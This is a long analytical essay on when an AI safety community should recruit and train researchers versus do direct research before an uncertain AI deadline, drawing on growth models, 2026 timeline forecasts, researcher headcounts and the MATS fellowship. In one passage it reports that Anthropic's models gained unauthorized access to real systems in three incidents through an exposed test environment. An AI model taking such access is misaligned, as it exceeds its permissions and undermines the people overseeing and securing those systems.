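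Sempere called this a Satan's apple scenario, after a puzzle by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple. Each slice is worth eating, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses Paradise. The paradox can arise for people as well as money. A movement might do better to put everyone into recruitment for twenty years than for nineteen, and better still for twenty-one, but if it recruited forever, nobody would do the direct work. The philosophers suggest picking a large finite number and stopping there. This avoids the worst outcome but doesn't identify the right number, whereas a deadline would, because waiting past it is worthless.

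Steep enough diminishing returns to direct work can remove the paradox. With 3% wage growth and the draft's other values, η must exceed about 0.89. The simulation uses 0.9, and its spending on direct work grows at 5.94% a year while money earns 6%. The simulated movement is therefore only just willing to spend at all, which helps explain why so many of its members start out earning and why its important changes take centuries.

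### Guesses, replies and the missing deadline

Sempere said that more work could produce realistic parameters. Some of the current ones are hard to interpret. The $2,000 donation represents 5% of a $40,000 salary, and with equal weights the ratio rule also gives each direct worker a budget of $2,000, which is too little for full-time research. The figure makes more sense if a "member" in direct work likewise contributes 5% of her time, but then 100,000 members amount to only 5,000 full-time people.

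The attrition rate is also a guess. One reader doubted that a movement needs active recruitment to avoid shrinking, since people often join after finding its ideas online. An author replied that data on people drifting away from effective altruism gave some support for the attrition. He added that earning to give still had no long-run role in versions of the model where the membership grew by itself. That supports the conclusion about earning to give, but a movement that grows by itself has much less need of paid recruiters.

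Another reader objected that people leave the movement in the model but money doesn't, even though donors also leave and charities change their aims. One of the authors replied that this lowers the return on money but leaves the qualitative results alone, except that the movement is more likely to be impatient. That exception is large, because with the draft's values a movement is patient only if its discount rate is below 6% − 0.9 × 3%, or 3.3%. If money left at the same 5% a year as people, the return would fall from 6% to 1%, and no movement with a positive discount rate would count as patient.

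A commenter on the published version warned that the value of FTX, major donor Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, could easily fall by 90%. FTX went bankrupt a year later, which supported the objection.

Readers also pointed out that successful direct work attracts members, as Ord's readers had said good research does. One author agreed that this could be important but did not know how to model it realistically. One suggestion was to count such work as recruitment when it brings in enough people.

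Members in the model do not age, which Sempere listed among its limitations. At 5% annual attrition, one in twenty would still be working sixty years after joining. Members also start at full productivity and gain no skill from experience, since their donations rise only with wages in the wider economy. Sempere and Trammell acknowledged leaving out research that makes later work more efficient. The model therefore includes recruitment but no training, mentoring or shared tools.

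The model's treatment of existential risk is a more serious limitation. The 2020 draft leaves the risk out, and Sempere noted that including it might favor less patience. The published version includes the yearly chance of catastrophe in the discount rate, but the movement cannot lower that chance. The model therefore omits the main benefit of direct work for a movement that tries to reduce existential risk.

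A deadline also raises the discount rate. Ord's forecast for transformative AI implies a yearly chance of about 4.5%, which is already above the 3.3% limit for patience. A deadline also makes the training lag matter more. With no deadline, two years of training would lower the value of a recruit from $25,000 to about $21,000. If nothing after the fifth year counted, the same training would lower her value from about $8,200 to $4,500.

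## Models that build capacity first and use it before a deadline

In Sempere and Trammell's model, there is no date after which research stops mattering, so the movement can wait centuries for the benefits of recruiting someone. A movement with a deadline has to stop recruiting at some point and have its members work on the problem itself. The simplest version of this choice can be solved exactly.

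### When to stop building

Suppose a group of K researchers grows at a yearly rate g while everyone recruits and trains, and stays the same size while everyone does direct work. The deadline is T years away and everybody knows it. If the group builds until τ years remain and then switches, it does

τ · K · e^(g(T − τ))

researcher-years of direct work. Switching earlier gives more years of research by a smaller group. The total is greatest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero, which happens at τ = 1/g. A group that can grow 20% a year should therefore spend its last five years on direct work, and one that can grow 40% a year should spend its last two and a half. If the deadline is already closer than 1/g, the group shouldn't build at all.

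Considering a single researcher gives the same answer. If capacity grows 20% a year, a researcher who spends a year building it adds a fifth of a researcher, and that addition takes five years to do one researcher-year of work. In general, at growth rate g, a year of capacity-building takes 1/g years to make up for the year of research it replaced.

With 20% growth and ten years to go, ten researchers who build for five years become 27 and do 136 researcher-years of direct work before the deadline, compared with 100 if they don't build at all. Switching to direct work two years earlier gives 128 researcher-years and switching two years later gives 122, so the timing doesn't have to be exact. But a group that keeps building until the final year does only 60, much less than if it had never recruited anyone.

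With attrition, recruiting has to stop earlier, because some recruits leave before they have done as much work as it took to recruit them. If 5% leave each year, the last 5.8 years before the deadline should go to direct work instead of the last five. The growth rate g does not subtract the people who leave.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Now suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, at a rate h, and people leave at a rate δ. A researcher can then expect to do 1/(h + δ) years of work before she leaves or the deadline arrives. A year of building adds g researchers, so it yields g/(h + δ) researcher-years. This beats a year of direct work only if

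g > h + δ

A constant hazard h corresponds to a median wait of 0.693/h years. With a five-year median, h is 0.139. Adding 5% attrition brings the right-hand side to 0.189, so a group that can grow 20% a year should build capacity. If the median is three years, h is 0.231 and the right-hand side is 0.281, so the same group should do direct work.

In the five-year case, a year spent building capacity yields 1.06 researcher-years, only slightly more than a year of direct research. If recruits need a year of training before they produce anything, the yield drops to 0.92 and direct research is better. With a three-year median, the yield is 0.71 even without the training delay.

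The next table gives the median deadline at which building capacity and direct work are equally good, ignoring the lag. If the median deadline is earlier than that, direct work is better.

| Growth while everyone builds | Break-even median at 5% attrition | Break-even median at 15% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9 years | building never pays |
| 20% | 4.6 years | 13.9 years |
| 25% | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
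| 40% | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |

A constant hazard also brings back the Satan's apple problem. The odds are the same every year, so a group that ought to build capacity this year ought to do so next year too, and never does any research. Adding a deadline solves this only if the deadline is known or becomes more likely as time passes.

### Diminishing returns

Both rules give all-or-nothing answers because they assume linear returns, meaning that twice as many builders bring in twice as many recruits and twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. In practice, the tenth builder will approach many people the other nine have already met, and the hundredth researcher will take a less promising question than the first.

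Suppose instead that the value of a year's research rises with the square root of the number of people doing it, so four times as many people achieve only twice as much. With a known deadline and 20% growth, everyone should still do direct work for the last five years. But some people should start much earlier, with about 7% of the group doing direct work fifteen years before the deadline, 23% at ten years and 50% at seven. The first few researchers are so valuable that it's worth giving up some growth to have them.

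Diminishing returns matter even more when nobody knows the deadline. With a median deadline of five years, 20% growth and 5% attrition, the linear rule assigns everyone to building capacity. With square-root returns, the best plan keeps about 64% of the group in direct work from the start, which also removes the Satan's apple problem. Putting everyone into direct work would lose less than 3% of that plan's value, so the choice hardly matters near the break-even point.

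### Dickens's thirty years of capacity-building

In 2021 Michael Dickens published a model of how quickly to spend money on AI safety research. In the model, a funder decides once a decade what share of its capital to spend on research and invests the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, arrives at an unknown date. If the funder has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and the funder can spend what is left on other good things. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2050, the funder does best by spending at most about 3% of its capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is about 5% a year in the first decade.

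A reader asked how this would work for labor, which seemed scarcer than money. Dickens replied that nobody can save labor up, so the question was just what to prioritize. The reader explained that they had meant the choice between direct work and getting more people to work on AI, which looks a lot like investing because it uses some labor now to have more later. Dickens agreed and said he hadn't been thinking of capacity-building in that way.

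He then ran the same model with new numbers, assuming that the movement had 1% of the labor it would probably need, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was still 2050. The best plan put all labor into capacity until 2050, and after that about 30% of each decade's labor into research.

Most of this follows from the movement starting with 1% of the labor it needs. At 20% a year, it takes 25 years to grow a hundredfold, so research in the first two decades is unlikely to be enough. But under the plan, there is also an even chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done any research. It is hard to imagine a real movement accepting that risk, or recruiting good researchers for thirty years without any research to show them.

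Dickens also objected that the model treats labor as gone once it is used, like money a funder spends, when someone who does research this year can do more next year. He suggested treating labor used for research as earning 0%, or losing 3% a year as people retire or quit. When he changed the program accordingly, the best plan still put everything into capacity for three decades. This isn't surprising, because over ten years a 20% return multiplies the labor by 6.2, while a 3% yearly loss leaves 74% of it.

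After 2080, the revised plan permanently returned to almost nothing but capacity-building. Dickens said he wasn't sure he was modeling the idea correctly. The later decades of the plan deserve no weight, because the original model also rewards capital left over after AGI. That reward makes sense for money, but much less for people whose job was to prevent a catastrophe that is no longer possible.

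### Cook and Corlouer's crunch time

The following year, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published two models for people who want to raise the chance that AGI goes well. The one they call the "alternate model" is closer to the problem of labor. A community owns a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. It can convert part of this stock into direct work, which helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Examples are applying safety ideas to current AI systems and asking developers or policymakers for favors. Cook and Corlouer call the conversion "crunching". In outline, the two stocks change as follows:

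dK/dt = r · K − x

dC/dt = c · x^0.3 − 0.5 · C

K is the stock that grows, C is the stock of direct work, and x is the rate of crunching. The growth rate r starts at 40% a year and falls toward 20%. The factor c declines as more groups compete to influence AI developers. Because the exponent is 0.3, crunching twice as hard in a given year produces only 23% more direct work.

Direct work decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, so 61% of it is still useful after one year and 37% after two. (Cook and Corlouer give 37% for one year, which looks like a mistake.) The chance of success depends on C when AGI arrives and follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the middle ones a lot, and the last ones little again.

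Growth and decay both favor crunching late, while the low exponent favors spreading it out. With median AGI dates of 2040 and 2050, the community should at first crunch only up to about 3% of its capacity a year under the best plan. With a median of 2030, the figure is 5–10%. In all three cases, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely date for AGI, because the community is still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling.

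These percentages are shares of capacity, not of people's time. In the model, crunched capacity is used up, as in Dickens's first attempt. That is reasonable for money or favors, but a researcher who does a year of direct work is still there afterward, so the community loses only the growth she would have produced. If capacity consisted entirely of people, using 5–10% of it a year would correspond to about 13–25% of their time at 40% growth, and 25–50% at 20% growth.

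The model also gives almost no weight to the years just after 2022, because the curve Cook and Corlouer fitted to the forecasts starts at zero and rises slowly. They acknowledged that a real chance of AGI within a few years would raise the initial rate of crunching.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), a follow-up published that December, described the alternate model as more useful for individuals and teams. Cook compared forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. Somebody certain of the wrong forecast could raise the chance of success by switching to the plan for the right one, by 18% or 45% depending on the direction of the mistake. Changing one's confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. Cook also noted that a lot of crunching builds capacity, since people learn skills by doing it.

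### How long research stays useful

Cook and Corlouer's main model is about money. A funder with $4 billion splits its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and earns a return on the money it hasn't spent. The table gives the best average annual spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
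|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The hard case has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. A funder far from the steep part of the curve does best to save until it can reach that part, but has no time to save if AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year in 2022, below every figure in the table.

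In this model, research loses only 3% of its value a year. The figure comes from a guess that between 1% and 30% of the research on 2022's large language models would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050. The calculation spread this loss over 38 years, which gives a yearly decay of 3–12%, but 2050 was only 28 years away, which gives 4–16%. The 3% is therefore a little optimistic for work on language models, though other research may last longer. Cook, who chose the parameters, said he thought about each one for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer than that.

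The 3% also has to account for researchers leaving, because Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers as part of the research stock. The question about language models doesn't cover how quickly they leave.

Direct work done early is partly out of date by the deadline, so the best time to switch to it is later than the 1/g rule implies. If direct work decays at a rate λ, the best time to switch is ln(1 + λ/g)/λ years before the deadline. With 20% growth, this is 4.7 years at 3% decay and 2.5 years at 50% decay, compared with five years without decay. A group that mostly tests and patches current systems should therefore build capacity for longer than one that proves theorems, provided it knows when the deadline is.

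### What growth rate to use

Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year, which implies a payback period of four to ten years. This growth rate already accounts for people leaving, so it should be compared with h alone. Building capacity is then worthwhile if the median deadline is more than 2.8 years away at 25% growth, or more than 6.9 years away at 10%.

These numbers describe a community in which only some people were recruiting, so growth might have been faster if everyone had recruited. But some of the growth would have happened without any recruiters, which lowers the true return on recruiting. Evidence from AI safety suggests that growth rates vary a good deal between periods and ways of counting.

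Forethought concludes that direct workers should pay more attention to early AI than funders do, based partly on an estimate of how valuable success would be. MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimated that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. If the two cases are equally likely, a researcher should therefore favor the 2027 case only if she can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more there.

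They found it plausible that experienced researchers can do this, because trained people would be the bottleneck and there would be no time to train more. By 2035, funders would have had more time to find uses for their money and might also be able to hire AI workers. They stressed that the numbers were so uncertain that making the estimates on another day could have changed which case came out ahead.

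### Forecasts from 2026

Forecasters give dates for several different events, few of which are exactly the deadline. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* proposes counting down to when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than to any particular capability. That is close to the deadline for research, which has to arrive before the decisions it could change.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecasts quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a developer would rather keep than all its human programmers. In August, Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

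On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that progress at the developer Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

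Estimates of the deadline depend heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important data. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against plans that fail if AI takes longer.

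Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By contrast, Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel whose median forecast for AGI is 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. AI could take over AI research well before it met that standard, so the panel's date may be years later than the deadline.

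The next table treats each date as certain and counts from November 2026.

| Forecast | Years away | Payback of 10 years (10% growth) | Payback of 5 years (20%) | Payback of 2.5 years (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | About 1 | Too late to build | Too late | Too late |
| Hassabis: AGI, 2028–2029 | 2–3 | Too late | Too late | Borderline |
| Ord's median: transformative AI, 2038 | 11–12 | Just worth building | Build | Build |
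| Expert panel's median: AGI, 2050 | 23–24 | Build | Build | Build |

Forecasters' track records give some support to the earlier dates, though 18 months of results is a short test for a forecast about 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

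Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says the charts behind the early forecasts measure tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. If he's right, a group that grows quickly could still have time to recover the labor it put into growing before the deadline.

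### Planning for both ends of the range

A single median is a poor guide when forecasts are this far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives even odds to the median deadline being one year away or 23 years away. With 20% growth and 5% attrition, a year of building yields 0.27 researcher-years in the early case and 2.5 in the late one. The average is about 1.4, more than the one year she spends, so she should build, even though in the early case she will probably lose most of what she put in.

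This counts a researcher-year as equally valuable in both cases. If Cotton-Barratt is right that early scenarios get far less work in total, an extra year of research is worth more there. Direct work becomes the better choice once research is worth about twice as much in the early case as in the late one. His median estimate would make it worth ten times as much. That figure may not apply here because he was comparing much longer periods, but a much smaller difference would be enough.

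Delaney also saw an advantage in preparing for early AI, because people who find they have more time can still change their plans, while those who find they have less may not be able to. One reader of his essay went further and suggested working on short timelines now and long timelines later. That is sensible for research that can wait, but Delaney had already pointed out that community-building can't be rushed at the end. If a group that could grow 20% a year waits three years to begin, it will be 45% smaller at every later date than if it had started immediately.

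## How recruitment has enlarged the AI safety field

Whether a group should build capacity depends heavily on how fast it can grow by recruiting, and some early guesses were very optimistic. In *The haste consideration*, Wage (2012) thought that most people could recruit someone at least as effective as themselves in less than two years if they were strategic about recruiting. He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

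Wage compared two lives. In the first, a woman does nothing altruistic for two years and then does as much good as she can for the rest of her life. In the second, she spends the two years recruiting one person as good as she is, and does nothing altruistic after that. The recruit does at least as much good as the woman would have done in the first life, so the second life is at least as good. Wage concluded that two years of recruiting could do as much good as the rest of a career.

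A researcher with 40 working years left can do 40 years of research. If she spends the first two recruiting someone, she and her recruit can each do 38 years, for a total of 76. The recruit's 38 years are 19 times the two she gave up.

### Where the doubling fails

Wage openly assumed that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. If the counterfactual share is instead 0.3, as in the earlier invented base case, the expected gain falls from 38 researcher-years to 11.4. If recruits also leave at 15% a year, they stay for about 6.6 years on average, and the expected gain is two researcher-years, the same as the recruiter gave up. With a deadline ten years away, the gain falls to 1.4, so she would have done better to stick to research.

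Wage expected readers to object that the woman in the first life might go on to recruit ten people. He answered that the recruit is at least as good as she is, and so would do something at least as good. His answer works only if recruits recruit others. If each of them brings in r more people on average over a career, and r is less than 1, one extra recruit eventually adds 1/(1 − r) people, counting herself. That is two people if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the chain continues until there is nobody left to recruit.

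A field that started with one person and doubled every two years would have 1,024 people after 20 years and more people than live on Earth after 66.

Nine years after Wage's essay, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in effective altruism seemed to believe the argument anymore. The movement's growth had fallen from over 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% in 2018–2020, and he had seen similar patterns in AI safety. The people he had led to do the most good were among his best friends from high school and a local discussion group, and his later recruits were harder to find and mattered less. He suggested that some students spend about one full-time month recruiting, and others a full-time year.

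Carey also complained that recruits stay attached to the priorities they joined with. A reader replied that recruiting can be worthwhile anyway. In the reader's example, one year of recruiting produces two years of work, and the recruiter later finds a cause ten times as good. If only a quarter of the work moves to the new cause, that half-year is worth five years on the old one. Carey said this had changed his thinking a lot, but he still considered recruiting a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because recruits change their minds less than people had hoped and the recruiter loses time she could have spent thinking.

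### Awareness, inclination and the S-curve

Cotton-Barratt tried to work out when recruiting beats direct work in *How valuable is movement growth?*, a 2015 working paper. His model describes each person by her awareness, meaning how much she knows about the movement, and her inclination, meaning how favorably she views it. Publicity raises awareness and advocacy raises inclination. A student who would love to work on AI safety but has never heard of it needs publicity, while one who has heard plenty about it and thinks it is silly needs advocacy, and more publicity may only irritate her.

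Cotton-Barratt valued activities by how they change the movement's long-term path. He found that the effect on growth is a key consideration when choosing activities for a young movement, while direct work is usually better for a fairly mature one. Raising awareness matters more than raising inclination if the movement has a fixed maximum size, if nearly everyone joins once they know enough, if inclination is very hard to change, or if early direct work is much more valuable than later direct work.

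The last condition holds when a deadline is near, which seems to favor publicity. But Cotton-Barratt also warned against controversy where people's opinions depend on those around them, or where a movement's reputation determines how large it can get. Like Ord, he thought direct work could attract people, especially in promising areas with no track record.

The paper took him a week or two, and he described some of his numerical estimates as "basically pulled out of my head". He would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten, but a reader replied that an error that large would not surprise him. Even a tenfold error could easily reverse a comparison between recruiting and research.

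Movements tend to follow an S-curve because their members do much of the recruiting. At first each member knows many people who might join, so the number of recruits rises with the number of members. Later, most of the people who would ever join have already done so, and growth slows to a stop. The simplest equation for this is

dN/dt = g · N · (1 − N/K)

where N is the number of members, g is the early growth rate and K is the largest size the movement can reach.

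Suppose the growth rate g is 25% a year and the maximum size K is 10,000 (both numbers are invented). A movement of 100 people is growing by about 25 people a year, so one extra recruit puts it permanently ahead by 1/25 of a year, or about two weeks. By the time the movement has nearly 10,000 members, this has added about 400 person-years. After that the recruit adds almost nothing, because the movement would have reached the same size anyway.

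| Members when the extra recruit joins | Person-years gained within 10 years | Person-years gained eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 9,000 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Without a deadline, joining a movement of 100 is worth ten times as much as joining a movement of 1,000. With a deadline in ten years, it is worth only about twice as much, because nine-tenths of the earlier recruit's effect comes after the deadline. Nobody knows the maximum size (K) the AI safety field can reach, though it probably rose when AI became a mainstream subject.

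### Counting the researchers

The most detailed headcounts come from Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed the organizations that work on reducing existential risk from AI and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, counting two half-time researchers as one. He based the estimates on staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and answers from people who worked there, then added independent researchers. He repeated the exercise in 2025 with a longer list of organizations.

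McAleese also collected other people's estimates. Benjamin Todd had estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, while a Vox article gave 50 for 2020. Benjamin Hilton published another estimate in January 2023, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*.

| Year | Technical researchers | Other AI safety staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
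| 2017 | About 30 | – | Todd |
| 2020 | About 50 | – | Vox |
| 2022 | About 100 | – | Todd |
| 2022 | About 300 | About 100 | McAleese |
| January 2023 | About 300 | About 100 | Hilton |
| 2025 | About 600 | About 500 | McAleese |

Hilton's 90% interval for the total ran from 200 to 1,000 people. He also guessed that another 800 were in supporting roles.

Comparing one row with the next gives a misleading growth rate. Vox's 50 and McAleese's 300 two years later imply growth of about 145% a year, but most of the difference comes from who did the counting. Todd's two figures imply 27% a year. McAleese's figures imply 26% for technical researchers and 40% for everyone, though the second rate is less reliable because readers disputed many of his numbers for policy groups in 2022.

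McAleese also fitted curves to the field's history, which showed growth of 28% a year in his 2022 analysis but only 21% in his 2025 analysis. Much of the drop comes from a change of method. In 2022 he assumed that each organization had grown steadily since its founding. In 2025 he assumed it had always been its current size, so all 30 of Google DeepMind's safety researchers are counted from 2010. This makes growth look slower because it enlarges the early field, raising the estimate for 2016 from under 50 technical researchers to over 100.

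An academic whose center was on McAleese's 2025 list pointed out that it counted people at AI safety organizations, while many researchers elsewhere do the same work without using the name. His own center had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge center said the list overcounted there, because perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the relevant topics. Counting authors gives a much larger field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 20,690 authors of 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. But about half of those papers are purely about ethics, and someone who co-writes one paper contributes far less than a researcher-year.

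A reasonable estimate of growth in the number of full-time technical researchers is therefore about 25% a year, with a wide margin of error. No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to have appeared, but if growth continued at 26%, there would be about 750 of these researchers by that autumn.

### How much of the growth recruiters caused

People also join the field because AI is in the news, and publication counts suggest that this effect is large. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that AI safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), roughly doubling every year. The conferences also grew, but if safety had kept its 0.5% share, they would have accepted only about 100 safety papers in 2025. The extra papers probably come from extra people, since *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) traces nearly all the long-run growth in computer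 science papers to a growing number of authors.

The number of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more plausible cause than better recruitment. Much of the research in the 2024 papers probably started after the release, and recruiters are unlikely to have become several times as effective within a year.

Paper affiliations support the same conclusion. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences, a dedicated safety organization, training program or funder was behind 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and about 150 of the 954 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS. So roughly 85% of the increase came from outside the organizations that do most of the deliberate recruiting.

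Recruiters could have caused more or less than 15% of the growth, because some of the outsiders may have learned about the problem from people inside these organizations, and some of the insiders would have come anyway. Many of the papers are about making chatbots harder to trick, which companies want for commercial reasons and may do little about existential risk.

Some of the growth in AI safety has drawn people away from other work. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarized more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field. He attributed the increase in AI safety staff partly to new people and partly to existing organizations changing direction. If a biosecurity researcher switches to AI safety, the AI safety field gains a researcher, but the total research labor on existential risk stays the same.

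An organizer who credits recruiters with all of the field's growth will badly overestimate what one recruit is worth. Suppose the field grows 26% a year while 5% of its people leave, so newcomers equal 31% of its size each year. If 40% of them come because of people already in the field, the field's own recruiting adds about 12% a year, or 7% after departures. (The 5% and the 40% are invented.) One extra recruit then leads to about two people after ten years, not the ten that the organizer would expect.

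### Students and people who change fields

Most recruiting is aimed at students, who are easy to reach through university groups and have long careers ahead of them. But they need time before they can do research. Suppose a student needs two years to finish her degree and one more for a fellowship and a job search, while an experienced engineer needs six months to learn the field. With a deadline in five years, the student does two years of research and the engineer does four and a half. With a deadline in 25 years, they do 22 and 24.5, so the lag hardly matters.

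Fellowships shorten the lag for people who already have some of the skills. MATS (2026), a program that trains AI safety researchers, lasts ten weeks and now runs three times a year. Some fellows in Anthropic's own program have already produced notable results, though a first result doesn't make someone an independent researcher. In one project, fellows found that a model trained on number sequences from another model that "loves owls" came to prefer owls too.

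Experienced people need less supervision, which makes them especially valuable to small organizations. They can also be harder to recruit, because they have more to give up and know fewer people in the field. Organizations looking for a head of operations often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced managers who don't share their aims. An experienced recruit who takes three times as much effort to find can still be the better choice if the deadline is close.

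### Moving 150 engineers

A company can redirect experienced people much faster than anyone can recruit them. In April, Anthropic began a large effort to harden its defenses, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

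The lag was very short because the engineers already worked at the company, knew its systems and could start when a manager asked them to. If they stayed for three months on average, which is a guess, the company got about 37 engineer-years out of the move. The 150 people are equal to a quarter of the number of technical AI safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025.

But the move did not add to the total supply of skill, because it shifted 150 existing engineers away from product work. Much of what they did was ordinary security and reliability engineering, which may help contain dangerous models but is not research on existential risk. Most of the teams then returned to their earlier work, so the yearly amount of safety work did not stay higher. The improved systems lasted, as did whatever the engineers learned, which might make a second move quicker.

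Persuading an engineer to move into existential risk research counts as growth for the field because she stays and can train others, even though it doesn't create a new engineer.

Managers also redirect labor to problems they already see. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In July it reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents, because an outside company had mistakenly left a test environment open to the internet.

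### The case against growing quickly

Ord worried that fast growth could dilute a movement and change its values. A more immediate worry is that newcomers arrive faster than experienced researchers can supervise them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. Organizations with money to spend therefore hire only people who can work almost independently, and turn away promising juniors.

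Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were on course to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about four times the 600 technical researchers counted a year earlier. If a third of those researchers could supervise three juniors each (both figures are invented), there would be room for 600 juniors. Each further recruit would then take a place from another, and her counterfactual share would be close to zero even if she would never have heard of the field without the recruiter.

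The interviews are good evidence of what employers find difficult, but they record impressions, and MATS did not measure output. MATS is also funded to train researchers, so it has an interest in promoting that training, but reporting that there are too many juniors for the available supervisors does little to promote it.

McAleese gave a reason to expect that output will keep up with numbers. He used Lotka's law, a regularity in how many papers researchers write. If C people publish one article each, about

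C / X^n

people publish X articles. For posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he found that C was about 80 over six months and n was about 2.3. That gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. Doubling C doubles every group, so there are twice as many very productive people and twice as many posts in total.

The calculation assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people already in the field, which critics of fast growth doubt. McAleese noted that more posts need not mean faster progress. One of his readers preferred Price's law, under which half of all contributions come from the square root of the number of contributors, or 20 people out of 400. If each top contributor's output stays constant as the field grows, doubling the field raises its output by only 41%.

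Output has not obviously suffered. New papers and forum posts on AI alignment rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, much faster than any of the headcounts, though many were forum posts, which are quicker to write than papers. Entry standards don't seem to have collapsed either, since many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. So far, the overload seems to have mostly kept people out rather than led organizations to hire badly.

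If that is right, the value of a recruit depends a lot on whether she can supervise. An experienced researcher who moves into the field and takes on three juniors makes room for people already waiting, while another student joins those waiting for a supervisor.

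## What the MATS programme gets from training and mentoring

Most newcomers learn research by doing a project under someone who has already done several. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) arranges such projects for about 120 people at a time, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its mentors come from AI developers, research nonprofits and government institutes.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

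Fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, two weeks longer than the autumn 2026 cohort. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. A research manager on MATS's staff also meets most fellows weekly to help plan the project and restart it when it stalls.

A fellow with a strong project and her mentor's endorsement can continue for another six or twelve months, while MATS pays for her stipend, housing and computing. MATS (2026) told applicants in January that about 75% of fellows do this. The extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program.

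Getting into MATS has become much harder. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the program, once put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were very proficient, some with experience in AI safety research. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, counts about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. About 600 reached mentor review, 120 (5.5% of all applicants) received offers, and 63 were waitlisted.

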